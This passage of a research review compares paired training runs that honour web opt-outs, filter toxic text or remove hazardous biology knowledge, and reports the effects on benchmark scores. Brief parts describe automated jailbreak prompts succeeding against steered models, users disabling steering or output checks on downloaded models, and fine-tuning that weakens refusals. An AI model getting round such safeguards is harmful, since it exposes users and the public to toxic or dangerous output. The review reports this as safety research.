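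Both differences are small enough to be noise. On the other nine tests, the model without opted-out text trailed on five, led on two and tied on two. Its largest deficits were 1.4 points on OpenBookQA and 1.3 on ARC Challenge, where Heineman's team saw scores vary by more than that within a single run. The model without news sites scored highest on ARC Challenge, although it had lost more text. CommonsenseQA is uninformative because all three models scored at about the chance level of 20%.

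The runs make a large general loss unlikely, but three single runs could not detect a loss of 0.3 points. A loss of that size would be equivalent to reducing training compute by very roughly a tenth, judging by the gain from longer training on FineWeb-Edu in the open-sci-ref comparison, which used different tests and budgets.

### News, tables and false claims

The third model shows what might happen if all news publishers opted out. Fan's team removed the sites of 1,158 listed publishers, which took out another 4% of the tokens, for a total of about 12%. As the table shows, the general scores stayed about the same.

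The team also used Pinocchio, a benchmark that sorts factual questions into categories. Removing the news sites did not lower scores on questions about facts that change over time or on political claims, where newspapers might be expected to help most. Fan and colleagues infer that newspapers may matter less than people expect. But the questions about changing facts come from Wikipedia and the political claims come from PolitiFact, a fact-checking site, so both categories favour facts that many websites repeat. Neither would include a local council vote that only one paper covered.

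Honouring opt-outs lowered scores in two other Pinocchio categories: facts found in tables, lists and databases, and claims altered to mislead a language model. Fan's team suggests that tables are common in the scientific and biomedical pages that the filter removed, and that newspaper articles help a model resist false claims. But they also report almost no change in performance for the run without news sites, which fits poorly with the explanation about newspapers.

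### Opted-out text added late in training

Training every model from scratch is expensive, so the team also tried a cheaper method. They took a model trained only on text without opt-outs and finished its training in several ways, either on more of that text or with some opted-out pages mixed in. During this final phase they gradually reduced the learning rate, which sets how much each batch of text changes the parameters. They tried this method with a final phase of 10 billion tokens after the first 90 billion, and again with a final phase of 100 billion after the first 1.6 trillion.

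The pages they put back came from 25 of the sites that had lost the most. Ten were news sites such as the BBC and the *New York Times* (about 1 billion tokens), nine were medical sites such as WebMD and BioMed Central (10 billion), and six covered mathematics and science (1.4 billion). These are the results after 1.7 trillion tokens.

| Added in the final phase | PubMedQA | Pinocchio, health and science | Reuters-QA | SciQ |
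|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61.4 | 44.5 | 65.1 | 90.0 |
| News | 61.2 | 44.7 | 64.6 | 90.2 |
| Medicine | 63.0 | 46.9 | 65.1 | 90.0 |
| Mathematics and science | 61.6 | 45.6 | 65.3 | 90.0 |

Adding the medical pages raised scores by 1.6 points on PubMedQA, which draws its questions from biomedical research papers, and by 2.4 points on Pinocchio's health and science questions. The other rows give a rough measure of the noise, since news or mathematics should make little difference to medical questions. Without the medical pages, scores varied by only 0.4 points on PubMedQA and 1.1 on Pinocchio, so both gains are larger than that variation.

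The longer run's gains from the medical pages are less convincing when compared with the shorter run. After 100 billion tokens, adding the same pages lowered the PubMedQA score from 57.4 to 57.0 and raised the Pinocchio score only from 41.5 to 42.1. The longer-trained model may have been better able to use specialist text, or luck may have played a part. If the larger gains are real, they are impressive for so little text. The team added the medical pages in proportion to their natural share of a corpus of about 4.5 trillion tokens, so they would have made up only about 0.2% of the final phase. By comparison, training on 17 times as many tokens raised the PubMedQA score of the model without opted-out text by only 4.0 points.

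By the same arithmetic, the news pages supplied only about 0.02% of the final phase, or 20 million tokens, so it isn't surprising that they made no difference on Reuters-QA, which is based on Reuters articles. The mathematics result is also weak evidence, because SciQ tests recall of textbook science, and Fan's team acknowledges that models this small can't reason well enough to show whether the missing pages matter for harder problems.

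A developer could fairly easily repair a loss confined to medicine by licensing a few medical sites and adding their text at the end of training. Some of the text may not need a licence. BioMed Central is an open-access publisher, so many of its papers are probably available from archives that permit crawling.

### What the models retained of *New York Times* articles

Honouring opt-outs is also meant to stop models from reproducing the work of owners who opt out. Fan's team sampled 12,800 *New York Times* articles, gave each model the first 256 tokens of an article, and compared the model's continuation with the original. On average, the longest passage shared by the continuation and the original was 8% shorter for the model trained without opted-out text.

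The team reports that this model also lost knowledge. On 1,000 four-choice questions about facts in the articles, it scored 27.5%, compared with 28.9% for the model trained on everything. But with 1,000 questions, each score has a sampling error of about 1.4 points, and both models were only slightly better than guessing. More training on permitted text made up the difference, evidently because other websites had reported many of the same facts. After 1.7 trillion tokens, a model trained without opted-out text scored 30.2%, and it still copied less than the model trained on everything for 100 billion tokens.

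Larger models might lose more knowledge if the sources disappear. GPT-4o answered 89.8% of the questions without seeing the articles, so a large model can learn far more of this knowledge than Fan's models did. Large models also memorise more. Among the Qwen2.5 models the team tested, the longest copied passage was over 50% longer for the 7-billion-parameter model than for the 0.5-billion-parameter one.

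### How copies hide the loss

A robots.txt file applies to a web address, but the same article may be available at many addresses. Fan's team searched FineWeb-Edu for documents that shared at least 50 consecutive words or word parts with pages from three sites that had opted out.

| Site | Matching documents, all text | Matching documents, opt-outs honoured |
|---|---|---|
| *New York Times* | 0.354% | 0.267% |
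| Medical Xpress | 0.702% | 0.637% |
| Stack Exchange | 0.539% | 0.348% |

Removing pages that had opted out cut the share of documents that matched the *New York Times* by only a quarter. Many of the remaining matches were articles that others had republished, often on blogs that had not opted out. In many cases, Medical Xpress had itself copied the text from elsewhere. For example, it carried a Stanford University press release about a blood test for chronic fatigue syndrome, which also appeared on an Australian health site that still allowed crawling. The remaining matches with Stack Exchange were mostly passages that users had quoted from other sources, such as lines from Poe's "The Raven".

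These copies probably explain some of the good results for news. Fan's runs left out certain websites, but the models still learned from copies of much of what those websites published. The models would probably lose more capability if developers also had to find and delete the copies. The researchers consider following each page's robots.txt the most practical approach, because it is hard to tell whether a document is a copy of something whose owner has opted out.

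### How many owners opt out

Fan's filter removed 8% of tokens because opt-outs covered roughly that share in January 2025. Longpre and colleagues found that the share of tokens restricted by robots.txt files in their three corpora rose from about 1% in mid-2023 to between 5% and 7% by April 2024. They forecast a further rise of two to four percentage points by April 2025, which is consistent with Fan's figure, although the corpora and lists of crawlers differ.

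Two later studies counted opt-outs in other ways. For *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) checked the million most visited websites and samples of FineWeb-Edu pages from those sites. For *Who sets the consent signal?*, Lawenda (2026) crawled 3,445,751 websites from Poland, the Czech Republic, Slovakia, Hungary and Germany in October 2026, using every domain in those countries that Common Crawl had recorded in recent months.

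| Study | Date of opt-outs | What the study counted | Share opted out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues | April 2024 | Tokens in three web corpora | 5–7% |
| Longpre and colleagues | April 2024 | Tokens from the largest sites in those corpora | 20–33% |
| Fan and colleagues | January 2025 | Tokens in FineWeb-Edu | 8% |
| Bouchaud and Ramaciotti | August 2025 | Tokens in FineWeb-Edu from before 2024, popular sites only | over 20% |
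| Bouchaud and Ramaciotti | August–September 2025 | The million most visited sites (GPTBot only) | 10.6% |
| Lawenda | October 2026 | Sites in five European countries | 0.70–3.82% |

Lawenda gives each site equal weight, and most sites are small, so the low European figures do not mean that owners have changed their minds. Large, professionally run sites are much more likely to opt out, and they hold a large share of the text. Suppose that 20 large sites have 1,000 pages each and 980 small ones have 50 pages each. If 6 of the large sites and 20 of the small ones opt out, that is 2.6% of the sites but 10% of the pages. In real data, Longpre's team found restrictions on 26.5% of the 2,000 largest sites and 3.4% of randomly chosen ones. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) examined a dataset of captioned images and found that sites that fully blocked GPTBot supplied 5.4 million of the 11.6 million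 samples from the 50 largest sources.

The same effect explains at least part of the difference between Fan's 8% and Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's 20%. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's sample of FineWeb-Edu left out unpopular sites, which rarely opt out, so the two figures do not show that opt-outs more than doubled in seven months.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 55.4% of news outlets rated high for factual reporting blocked GPTBot, compared with 3.7% of those rated low. They also used the FineWeb-Edu classifier to score samples of a general web corpus for educational quality, and found no decline over the years. Opt-outs could therefore make the news in a corpus less reliable without much effect on scores in the school-style tests that researchers usually run.

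Lawenda's counts are too low because he took his list of sites from Common Crawl, which rarely records a site that blocks its crawler. To estimate how many were missing, he drew 10,000 domains at random from Slovakia's official registry. Of those he could reach, 4.30% had opted out, compared with 2.94% on the Common Crawl list, so the list left out about a third of Slovak opt-outs. Both of Fan's corpora also lack early objectors of this kind.

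### Platform defaults

Many site owners have never edited a robots.txt file. The company that hosts their site or supplies its software writes one, so whether they opt out depends on that company's default. Shoptet, a platform for online shops, switched on an opt-out from AI training between mid-August and mid-September 2026. By October its setting accounted for 78% of Czech opt-outs. Lawenda calculates that without it, the Czech opt-out rate would fall from 3.82% to 0.84%.

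Few site owners change their platform's default setting. Opt-outs that are on by default appear on 60% to 95% of a platform's sites, while those that owners must switch on appear on at most 2.1%. Cloudflare, which delivers web pages for many sites, offers its customers a ready-made robots.txt file that blocks AI crawlers, but only 0.3% to 2.1% of its sites in the five countries use it. If a company that ran a tenth of a country's websites made such a setting the default, it would add roughly 6 to 9 percentage points to the national opt-out rate, which is more than the current total in any of the five countries. The company could undo that increase just as quickly by changing the default back.

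Shoptet's opt-out is an extra line, in a format Cloudflare introduced in 2025, that permits search and forbids AI training without naming any crawler. This avoids the risk of disappearing from search, but a developer who checks only for blocked crawler names, as Fan's team did, would miss it.

The effect on a model would depend on which platform made the change. Online shops contain little of the explanatory text that FineWeb-Edu's creators looked for, so Shoptet's decision probably removed very little useful training text. A similar default on a large blogging service or a platform for scientific journals could remove text that is harder to replace.

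The kind of text lost would matter more than the lower token count. Under the Chinchilla law, giving up 8% of a 10-trillion-token dataset would raise the loss by about 0.002. Giving up 45%, about the share of C4 covered by restrictive terms of service, would raise it by about 0.017. Both figures assume that the missing text is no better than the rest. That assumption becomes less safe as more owners object, because opt-outs are concentrated among large news, science and medical sites, and Fan's runs removed no more than about 12%.

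## Paired training runs with toxic text removed

How much capability a toxicity filter removes depends mainly on how strict it is. In paired runs from 2021 and 2023, removing a few per cent of the text made little difference to performance on ordinary tasks. With the strictest filter, which deleted 78% of the documents, a 1.4-billion-parameter model predicted text about as well as a model a third of its size trained on unfiltered text. Filtering also tended to make models worse at recognising abuse. Later experiments have therefore tried either keeping toxic text and correcting the model afterwards, or rewriting the text before training.

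### How toxicity filters work

Developers find toxic text with lists of websites, lists of words, or classifiers (Arnett, Jones and colleagues, *Toxicity of the Commons*, 2024). Excluding every page from listed websites works fairly well against pornography but misses abuse on ordinary sites. It also reduces the amount of LGBTQ+ text and African-American English in a corpus.

A word-list filter deletes any document that contains a listed word. The creators of the web corpus C4 used one based on a public list of obscenities. The method ignores context, so it removes discussions of slurs along with the slurs themselves. In one set of historical newspapers, Arnett's team found many uses of "bitch", all referring to dogs or other animals.

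Classifiers take more context into account. The best known is Perspective API, which was trained on online comments that people had labelled. It gives each text a score from 0 to 1 that estimates how likely the text is to be toxic, not how severe the toxicity is. The model developer chooses a threshold and removes everything that scores higher, so a lower threshold makes the filter stricter.

The same threshold can remove very different amounts of text. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, removed 24% of C4 with a threshold of 0.5. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, report that only 0.6% of C4 documents scored that high. This is partly because Welbl's team used a version of C4 already filtered with the word list, while Longpre's team used one without that step. The share of text kept is therefore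 a better guide to a filter's strictness than its threshold.

Toxicity classifiers make mistakes on text unlike the comments they were trained on. When Arnett's team tried one on old books and newspapers, it gave higher scores to passages with many capital letters or words such as "fear" and "army". Classifiers also tend to associate the names of minority groups with abuse. Among outputs that Perspective flagged from Welbl's most heavily filtered model, 30.2% contained the word "gay", and human raters judged most of the highest-scoring outputs harmless.

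Filters correctly flag some text that is also well written. Longpre and colleagues found that books had the most profanity and sexual content of any source in the Pile, and some of the highest quality scores. Developers still filter such material. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing "not safe for work" content before pretraining.

### The cost of strict filtering in 2021

Welbl's team trained 1.4-billion-parameter models on C4 with three filter thresholds, using the same number of training steps for each. They also trained a 417-million-parameter model on unfiltered C4. The table shows the loss on three kinds of text and the share of harmless prompts for which Perspective rated at least one of 25 continuations toxic.

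| Model | Documents kept | Loss, least toxic web text | Loss, most toxic web text | Loss, Wikipedia | Prompts with a toxic continuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion, unfiltered | 100% | 2.30 | 2.62 | 2.87 | 44% |
| 1.4 billion, threshold 0.2 | 85% | 2.33 | 3.16 | 2.93 | 28% |
| 1.4 billion, threshold 0.1 | 57% | 2.32 | 3.28 | 2.97 | 20% |
| 1.4 billion, threshold 0.05 | 22% | 2.47 | 3.52 | 3.14 | 17% |
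| 417 million, unfiltered | 100% | 2.55 | 2.91 | 3.19 | not given |

The loss rose most on toxic text, which was the purpose of the filter, so the columns for harmless web text and Wikipedia are better measures of lost capability. On those, the strictest filter was equivalent to cutting training compute by about 55% to 65%, and the mildest by very roughly 10% to 20%. These estimates come from interpolating between the two unfiltered models and assume that both saw the same number of tokens. The strictest filter also reduced accuracy on LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can supply the last word of a passage, from 50.1% to 34.9%. However, the share of outputs that human raters found grammatical, comprehensible and consistent with the prompt changed by no more than four percentage points.

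Filtering affected some groups more than others. The unfiltered model predicted sentences about male and female actors equally well, but filtering raised loss more on the sentences about women. It also raised loss more on tweets in African-American English than on tweets in white-aligned English, although the unfiltered model already did much worse on the African-American English tweets (a loss of 5.53, against 4.77). African-American English made up only 0.07% of C4 documents, so a classifier biased against it can remove much of the little text a model could learn it from.

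A developer could reduce toxic output without removing any training data. Welbl's team had the model trained on unfiltered data write up to four continuations, and used a separate classifier to pick the first that seemed clean, or the least toxic if none did. With this method, 5% of harmless prompts had a toxic continuation, compared with 17% for the strictest data filter alone. The extra continuations take computation every time someone uses the model, and anyone with a copy of the model can skip the check.

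### Toxicity and quality filters compared

In 2023, Longpre's team tested a wider range of filters on models with 1.5 billion parameters. They trained each model on about 185 billion tokens, regardless of the size of the filtered corpus. For question answering and recognising toxicity, they fine-tuned every model on the task before testing it, so those results include any ability the model regained through fine-tuning. They measured toxic output without fine-tuning. The table gives percentage changes relative to the model trained on unfiltered C4.

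| Text removed from C4 | Text kept | Question answering | Recognising toxicity | Toxic output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity above 0.95 | 98% | +0.2 | −0.7 | 0.0 |
| Toxicity above 0.9 | 95% | −0.7 | −0.9 | −9.0 |
| Toxicity above 0.7 | 86% | −1.2 | −1.6 | −23.8 |
| Toxicity above 0.5 | 76% | −2.0 | −1.8 | −35.0 |
| Toxicity above 0.3 | 61% | −2.7 | −5.2 | −52.1 |
| Least toxic documents | 92% | +1.7 | +1.4 | +15.6 |
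| Low quality, mildest filter | 91% | +2.5 | −0.1 | +7.3 |
| Low quality, strictest filter | 46% | +0.7 | +1.8 | +9.6 |

Stricter toxicity filters made the models' output less toxic but also made the models worse at answering questions and recognising toxicity. With the strictest filter, the largest losses in question answering were on questions drawn from the web (4.4%) and Wikipedia (3.8%), while academic questions lost only 0.3%. Quality filtering improved question answering and, except at its mildest setting, toxicity recognition. It also made the models' output more toxic, perhaps because the quality classifier favoured text resembling books.

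Longpre and colleagues caution that the loss in question answering may come from having less data, but they did not test this by removing the same amount of text at random. The kind of text removed seems to matter more than the amount, since removing the least toxic 8% of documents improved question answering, as did removing more than half the corpus for low quality.

Most of these differences are small enough that they could be noise, because the team had the resources for only one run per filter. The paper's two sets of scores for unfiltered C4 differ by 1.9 points on one test of recognising toxicity. The steady decline across five thresholds is more convincing than any single figure. Toxicity filters also had similar effects on toxic output and recognition when applied to the Pile.

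The team also tried C4's original word list, which removed 21% of the text and reduced toxic output by 25.6%. A classifier with a threshold of 0.7 achieved nearly the same reduction by removing only 14%.

### Keeping toxic text and correcting the model later

Longpre's team suggested that developers prioritise recognising toxicity during pretraining, since later methods can suppress toxic output. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) went further and deliberately added toxic text. They trained Olmo-1B, a one-billion-parameter model, on C4 mixed with posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. They varied the 4chan share from 0% to 25% while keeping the amount of C4 text constant, so the training sets grew from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens. They trained each version twice.

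The proposed mechanism concerns how a model stores concepts. Many concepts correspond to directions in the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. A model has more concepts than dimensions, so the directions overlap. If toxic text is rare in training, the direction for toxicity may overlap so heavily with others that suppressing it damages unrelated abilities. More toxic examples should reduce this overlap.

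The team first checked this in a tiny model that had to store twelve patterns in four dimensions. As they made the rare patterns more common in training, those patterns overlapped less with the others. In Olmo-1B, they trained simple classifiers called probes to detect toxic text from the activations of single attention heads, components that combine information from different parts of a text. Average accuracy was about 0.9 percentage points higher in the model trained with 25% 4chan text, and more heads reached high accuracy. This supports the idea only indirectly, because probe accuracy measures how well activations distinguish toxic from harmless text, not how much the toxicity direction overlaps with other concepts.

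The researchers then steered the models as they generated text, shifting the activations of 30 attention heads away from toxicity at three strengths. They also tried other corrections, including direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two answers. The table compares the model trained only on C4 with the one trained with 10% 4chan text, on two sets of prompts. Toxicity is scored from 0 to 100, and loss is measured on ordinary web text.

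| Training data | Correction | Toxicity, ToxiGen | Toxicity, RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 only | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| C4 only | Weak steering | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| C4 only | Medium steering | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| C4 only | Strong steering | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| C4 only | DPO | 38.9 | 29.7 | 2.71 |
| 10% 4chan | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan | Weak steering | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
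| 10% 4chan | Medium steering | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| 10% 4chan | Strong steering | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |
| 10% 4chan | DPO | 27.5 | 13.0 | 2.73 |

Before steering, the model trained with 4chan text was more toxic than the C4 model. With weak steering, it was less toxic and had a lower loss than the C4 model with medium steering. The advantage is less clear with stronger steering. At a loss of about 2.85, the 4chan model was much less toxic on ToxiGen but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts. The team had also used ToxiGen texts to train its probes, which may have improved results on that test. Reaching the lowest toxicity scores raised the loss to 3.23, which is equivalent to guessing among 25 tokens, up from 14 before steering.

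The DPO results are better evidence that the benefit extends beyond steering. Adding 4chan text more than halved toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts after DPO and raised the loss by only 0.02. It helped ordinary fine-tuning on example answers much less, lowering ToxiGen toxicity from 39.3 to 37.6.

Adding the 4chan text did little harm to general ability. Average accuracy on eight benchmarks stayed between 51% and 52%. Among models trained on equal numbers of tokens, MMLU scores rose from 31.2% with no 4chan text to 32.8% with 20% 4chan text, then fell to 31.4% with 25%. The benefit for steering peaked at a lower share of 4chan text, about 10%.

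These experiments don't show that developers should stop filtering. The results suggest that a model needs some examples of toxicity, but C4 is unusually clean and 4chan unusually abusive, so an ordinary web corpus may already contain enough. All the toxic text came from one forum, and the models were small and briefly trained. Models that anyone can download also carry a particular risk, because a user who switches off the steering gets a model more toxic than the one trained on clean data.

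Li's team also tested whether automatically generated prompts could make the models produce harmful answers. With strong steering, these attacks succeeded on 46% of 200 prompts against the C4 model and 38.5% against the 4chan model. With so few prompts, the difference could easily be due to chance.

### Unsafe images

A recent experiment with image generators found almost no loss of quality from filtering. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model on about 8 million captioned images, varying the share that a classifier judged unsafe because of nudity, violence or similar content. Removing all the unsafe images changed the standard measure of image quality, on which lower is better, from 27.9 to 28.1. Scores across all the training sets ranged from 26.3 to 28.1. The filtered model also scored lowest on a measure of human preference, but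 by a tiny margin, and its images matched their captions as well as those of any other model in the experiment.

The filter deleted only 1.2% of the images, so a large loss would have been surprising. Longpre's mildest toxicity filter removed about 2% of C4 and also did not visibly harm question answering. The image measures cover general quality, so they would not show whether the model had become worse at drawing, say, medical scenes or classical nudes.

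Filtering reduced unsafe outputs but left many. The researchers used 10,000 prompts, 90% of them written to elicit unsafe images. Removing the unsafe training images lowered the share of unsafe outputs from 20.6% to 16.6%. Removing every image that any of four classifiers flagged, another 14.7% of the collection, lowered it only to 13.6%. A model trained on filtered real images, instead of the computer-generated ones in the main experiment, produced unsafe images 23.1% of the time. Friedrich and colleagues think the model can combine harmless elements into an unsafe picture. Replacing the component that interprets prompts with one trained to ignore unsafe meanings helped more than stricter filtering, lowering the share to 9.6%.

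Fine-tuning the filtered model on a small set of attractive and entirely safe images undid some of the benefit, raising its unsafe share from 16.6% to 25.3%. This was a larger increase than the 4.4 to 6.0 points seen in the models trained on unfiltered or more contaminated data, but the filtered model remained the safest.

### Rewriting toxic text

Rewriting toxic passages is meant to remove the abuse while keeping the information. This matters most for openly licensed corpora, which have little text to spare. Arnett and colleagues proposed rewriting for the old books and newspapers in Common Corpus. Their classifier scores a passage from 0 to 3 on each of five kinds of bias or violence. A language model rewrites passages with a high total, and milder ones stay in the corpus with a warning attached. The paper doesn't measure how this affects a trained model. *Generative Data Refinement* (2025)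 reports that a capable general-purpose model can do the rewriting without special training on toxic text.

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tested rewriting unsafe text in the pretraining data of 1.7-billion-parameter models. They scored web text for safety and had an 8-billion-parameter model turn unsafe passages into explanations, lessons or conversations. For example, a page about postcards of lynchings became a parent's conversation with a child about racism. After pretraining, they taught all the models to refuse harmful requests, then fine-tuned them on school mathematics, which often weakens refusals. Finally, they measured how often the models complied with harmful requests.

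| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| All text, unmodified | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
| Safest text plus rewritten text | 33.6% |
| The same, plus examples of refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral lessons | 20.0% |

Deleting unsafe text made the model slightly less safe on this test, whereas Friedrich's filtered image model stayed the safest after fine-tuning. One possible reason is that a language model must recognise a harmful request to refuse it, and the image model was not trained to refuse. O'Brien and colleagues contrast Maini's result with their own on hazardous knowledge, where filtering gave more lasting protection. Insults and threats need little specialist knowledge, so a model can produce them after seeing few examples.

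Maini and colleagues report that their full method performed about as well as training on unmodified text across nine standard benchmarks. They are less consistent about unnecessary refusals, mentioning a modest loss of helpfulness in the introduction but finding none in the results section. Producing 100 billion tokens of rewritten text with an 8-billion-parameter model requires at least 1.6 × 10²¹ operations, enough to train a 1.7-billion-parameter model on about 157 billion tokens. But a developer can reuse the rewritten text for many models, and the team has published its own.

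In *Detoxification for LLM*, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured a clearer loss, though in fine-tuning rather than pretraining. They rewrote a collection of hate speech and fine-tuned four older models on the result. The table shows accuracy on MMLU and how often at least one of 25 continuations was toxic, for the kinds of abuse the rewritten text covered.

| Model | Toxicity before | Toxicity after | MMLU before | MMLU after |
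|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 54% | 18% | 31.8% | 30.8% |
| LLaMA2-7B | 59% | 16% | 40.9% | 38.6% |
| OPT-6.7B | 79% | 16% | 34.1% | 32.8% |
| Falcon-7B | 59% | 13% | 39.3% | 35.1% |

After correction for guessing, three of the models lost about 14% of their MMLU score and Falcon lost 29%, although the paper calls the effect negligible. The models' writing also became more repetitive. In GPT2-XL's output, the proportion of distinct three-word sequences fell by half.

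Rewriting may not have caused all of these losses. Shao's team compared the fine-tuned models with the originals, so the losses include any harm from fine-tuning on a narrow collection of short texts. They also fine-tuned GPT2-XL on a simpler rewrite that barely reduced its toxicity, and its MMLU score still fell to 31.1%, most of the way to the 30.8% it scored with the full method.

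## Paired training runs with hazardous knowledge removed

Filters for hazardous knowledge have removed almost a tenth of the training text with little effect on general test scores. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien and colleagues) and Anthropic's *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues) both reported paired runs in August 2025. In both studies the filtered models scored lower on the hazardous subjects, and any losses elsewhere were too small to distinguish from noise. But the tests of harmless science went no further than college exams, so they could not detect a loss of research-level knowledge.

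### Why researchers test by proxy

Publishing a test of dangerous knowledge would spread that knowledge. Both groups therefore used WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a multiple-choice test public since March 2024. Its questions cover facts that are harmless in themselves but closely related to dangerous work. The idea is that a model without this background is unlikely to have the dangerous knowledge that builds on it. Because the questions are harmless, O'Brien's team could also describe its data and results fairly openly.

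The biology part, WMDP-Bio, has 1,273 questions with four choices each. Its creators also collected 66,360 papers on general biology and a separate set of research papers on the target domain. O'Brien's team took its search terms from the second set. The creators put the cost of producing the WMDP questions and papers at more than $200,000.

Many WMDP-Bio questions are easy to guess. O'Brien's team found that always choosing the longest answer gives a score of 46%, and three large language models that saw only the choices scored between 50% and 55%. The team therefore used two harder versions of the test. One drops the 405 questions that all three models guessed correctly, which leaves 868. The other has 1,076 questions and hides the choices. To score this second version, the team computed how probable each of the four answers was as a continuation of the question, adjusted for length, and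 counted the most probable one as the model's answer.

A filter that searches for virology terms will delete many papers about hepatitis or vaccines but seldom a page about contract law. Any loss of capability should therefore be largest in subjects close to the filtered material. O'Brien's team split MMLU's 57 subjects accordingly. High-school and college biology represent the closest harmless knowledge, and 53 other subjects represent everything else, although a few of these, such as anatomy and clinical knowledge, are also close to biology. The team left out virology and medical genetics because they overlap with WMDP-Bio. Chen's team, whose filter covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, used MMLU's chemistry and biology questions to represent the closest subjects.

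### How O'Brien's team filtered

A language model extracted terms, and the team kept the 6,178 for which at least 40% of occurrences were in papers on the target domain. A term could therefore be more common in harmless biology papers than in target-domain papers and still count against a document. The list includes "bioinformatics" and "memory B cells".

The strictest version used only the word list and removed 8.4% of documents in the main phase of pretraining (500 billion tokens) and 9.4% in the final phase (50 billion tokens). In the other versions, the classifier checked the flagged documents in one or both phases, which roughly halved the share removed in the final phase. The classifier examined long documents in pieces and rejected a document if any piece had more than about a 1% estimated probability of belonging to the target domain. A lenient version raised this cut-off to 50% and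 removed only 0.9% of documents in the main phase and 2.0% in the final phase.

Filtering added little computation. The team measured 3.14 × 10²² operations for training one model. (The usual approximation gives a lower figure, mainly because it ignores some calculations that the team repeated to save memory.) The most thorough version of the filter took 2.6 × 10²⁰ operations, or 0.83% as many. About half of those were used to generate example documents for training the classifier, a step that a developer needs to do only once. Most of the rest depends on the amount of text, not the size of the model, so the percentage would be smaller for a larger model trained on the same text.

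The filter removed a lot of harmless text, even with the classifier's check. The team's samples of removed documents include a report on oil prices that mentions Covid, a Wikipedia article about a basketball tournament that the pandemic cut short, and a programmer's question about protecting compiled code. Losing these does no noticeable harm. The samples also include a review of whether infections cause Crohn's disease and a study of patients with hepatitis B, and papers like these are harder to replace. Removing single tokens, as Rathi and Radford did, discards less harmless text.

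### Scores with and without the filter

The table shows accuracy in per cent for the unfiltered model and five filtered models. "Both steps" means the word list followed by the classifier.

| Filter, main phase | Filter, final phase | WMDP-Bio, 868 questions | WMDP-Bio, choices hidden | MMLU | PIQA | LAMBADA | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 76.4 | 47.1 | 55.8 |
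| Word list | Word list | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 75.7 | 47.3 | 55.9 |
| Word list | Both steps | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 | 76.9 | 54.1 | 55.8 |
| Both steps | Both steps | 35.3 | 25.7 | 43.9 | 78.4 | 51.8 | 55.4 |
| Both steps | Word list | 36.8 | 25.2 | 43.2 | 77.2 | 48.9 | 55.7 |
| Both steps, lenient | Both steps, lenient | 38.0 | 29.4 | 44.1 | 77.0 | 46.9 | 55.3 |

All the filters lowered WMDP-Bio scores. For the model that O'Brien and colleagues consider their best, the word list filtered the data in the main training phase and both steps filtered it in the final phase. After correction for guessing, this model scored 50% lower than the unfiltered model on the 868 questions and 84% lower when the answer choices were hidden. The lenient filter removed far fewer documents but still lowered the score with hidden choices by 61%, so a small share of the text evidently supplied much of the target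 knowledge.

On the general tests, the best filtered model averaged 1.8 points higher than the unfiltered one. Almost all of that gain came from LAMBADA, and scores on it were erratic in these runs. EleutherAI's *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*, the download page for the unfiltered model, lists its LAMBADA score as 63.0% before the final training phase and 47.1% after it. The paper also reports an experiment in which the team trained two finished models further on multiple-choice questions. There the unfiltered model started at 51.9% on LAMBADA, not 47.1%. After the extra training, it scored 61.6% and the filtered model 61.7%, so filtering had probably not improved anything. On the other three tests, the unfiltered model averaged 59.0% and the filtered ones between 58.3% and 59.2%.

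MMLU is the only general test on which all five filtered models did worse, by 0.1 to 1.8 points. Using the word list in both phases lowered the score by 1.7 points, or about 9% of the unfiltered model's margin above chance. The agreement among the five is limited evidence of a real loss, because the team compared them all with one unfiltered run. If that run happened to score unusually high, all five filtered models would look worse by comparison.

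Scores from the end of the main phase also suggest that chance played a part. At that point, the model filtered with the word list was 0.7 points ahead of the unfiltered one on MMLU, while the model filtered with both steps was 1.8 points behind, even though less text had been removed from its training data. It is hard to see why a milder filter would do more damage. However, after the extra multiple-choice training, the best filtered model trailed by 2.0 points (41.6% to 43.6%), up from 1.0 before it. Overall, the runs are compatible with no loss on MMLU or with a loss of about two points.

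The biology subjects matter most here because they are closest to the removed knowledge, but the paper shows their scores only as bars in a chart, without numbers. O'Brien and colleagues describe the effects of filtering on general capabilities, including biology, as minor. High-school and college biology together have only a few hundred questions, so each model's score has a sampling error of about two points, which could easily hide a modest loss.

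O'Brien and colleagues were surprised that removing about a tenth of the data did so little harm, and they now think filtering too little is a more common problem than filtering too much. The result is less surprising given that they repeated some of the remaining text to keep the token count the same, so only losing a particular kind of text could do significant harm. Apart from some MMLU subjects, the general tests have almost no questions about medicine or microbiology.

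### Replacing the removed text with harmless biology

A biology filter removes a disproportionate amount of scientific text, so O'Brien's team replaced the documents removed from the final training phase of its best model with others that the classifier had cleared. Many of the replacements were about harmless biology and medicine.

The replacement seems to have helped. The best model and the one filtered with the word list throughout shared the same main phase and differ only in the last 50 billion tokens. The best model scored 1.6 points higher on MMLU and almost matched the unfiltered model. Its WMDP-Bio scores were about as low as the word-list model's, with 1.4 points less on the 868 questions and 2.3 points more with the choices hidden.

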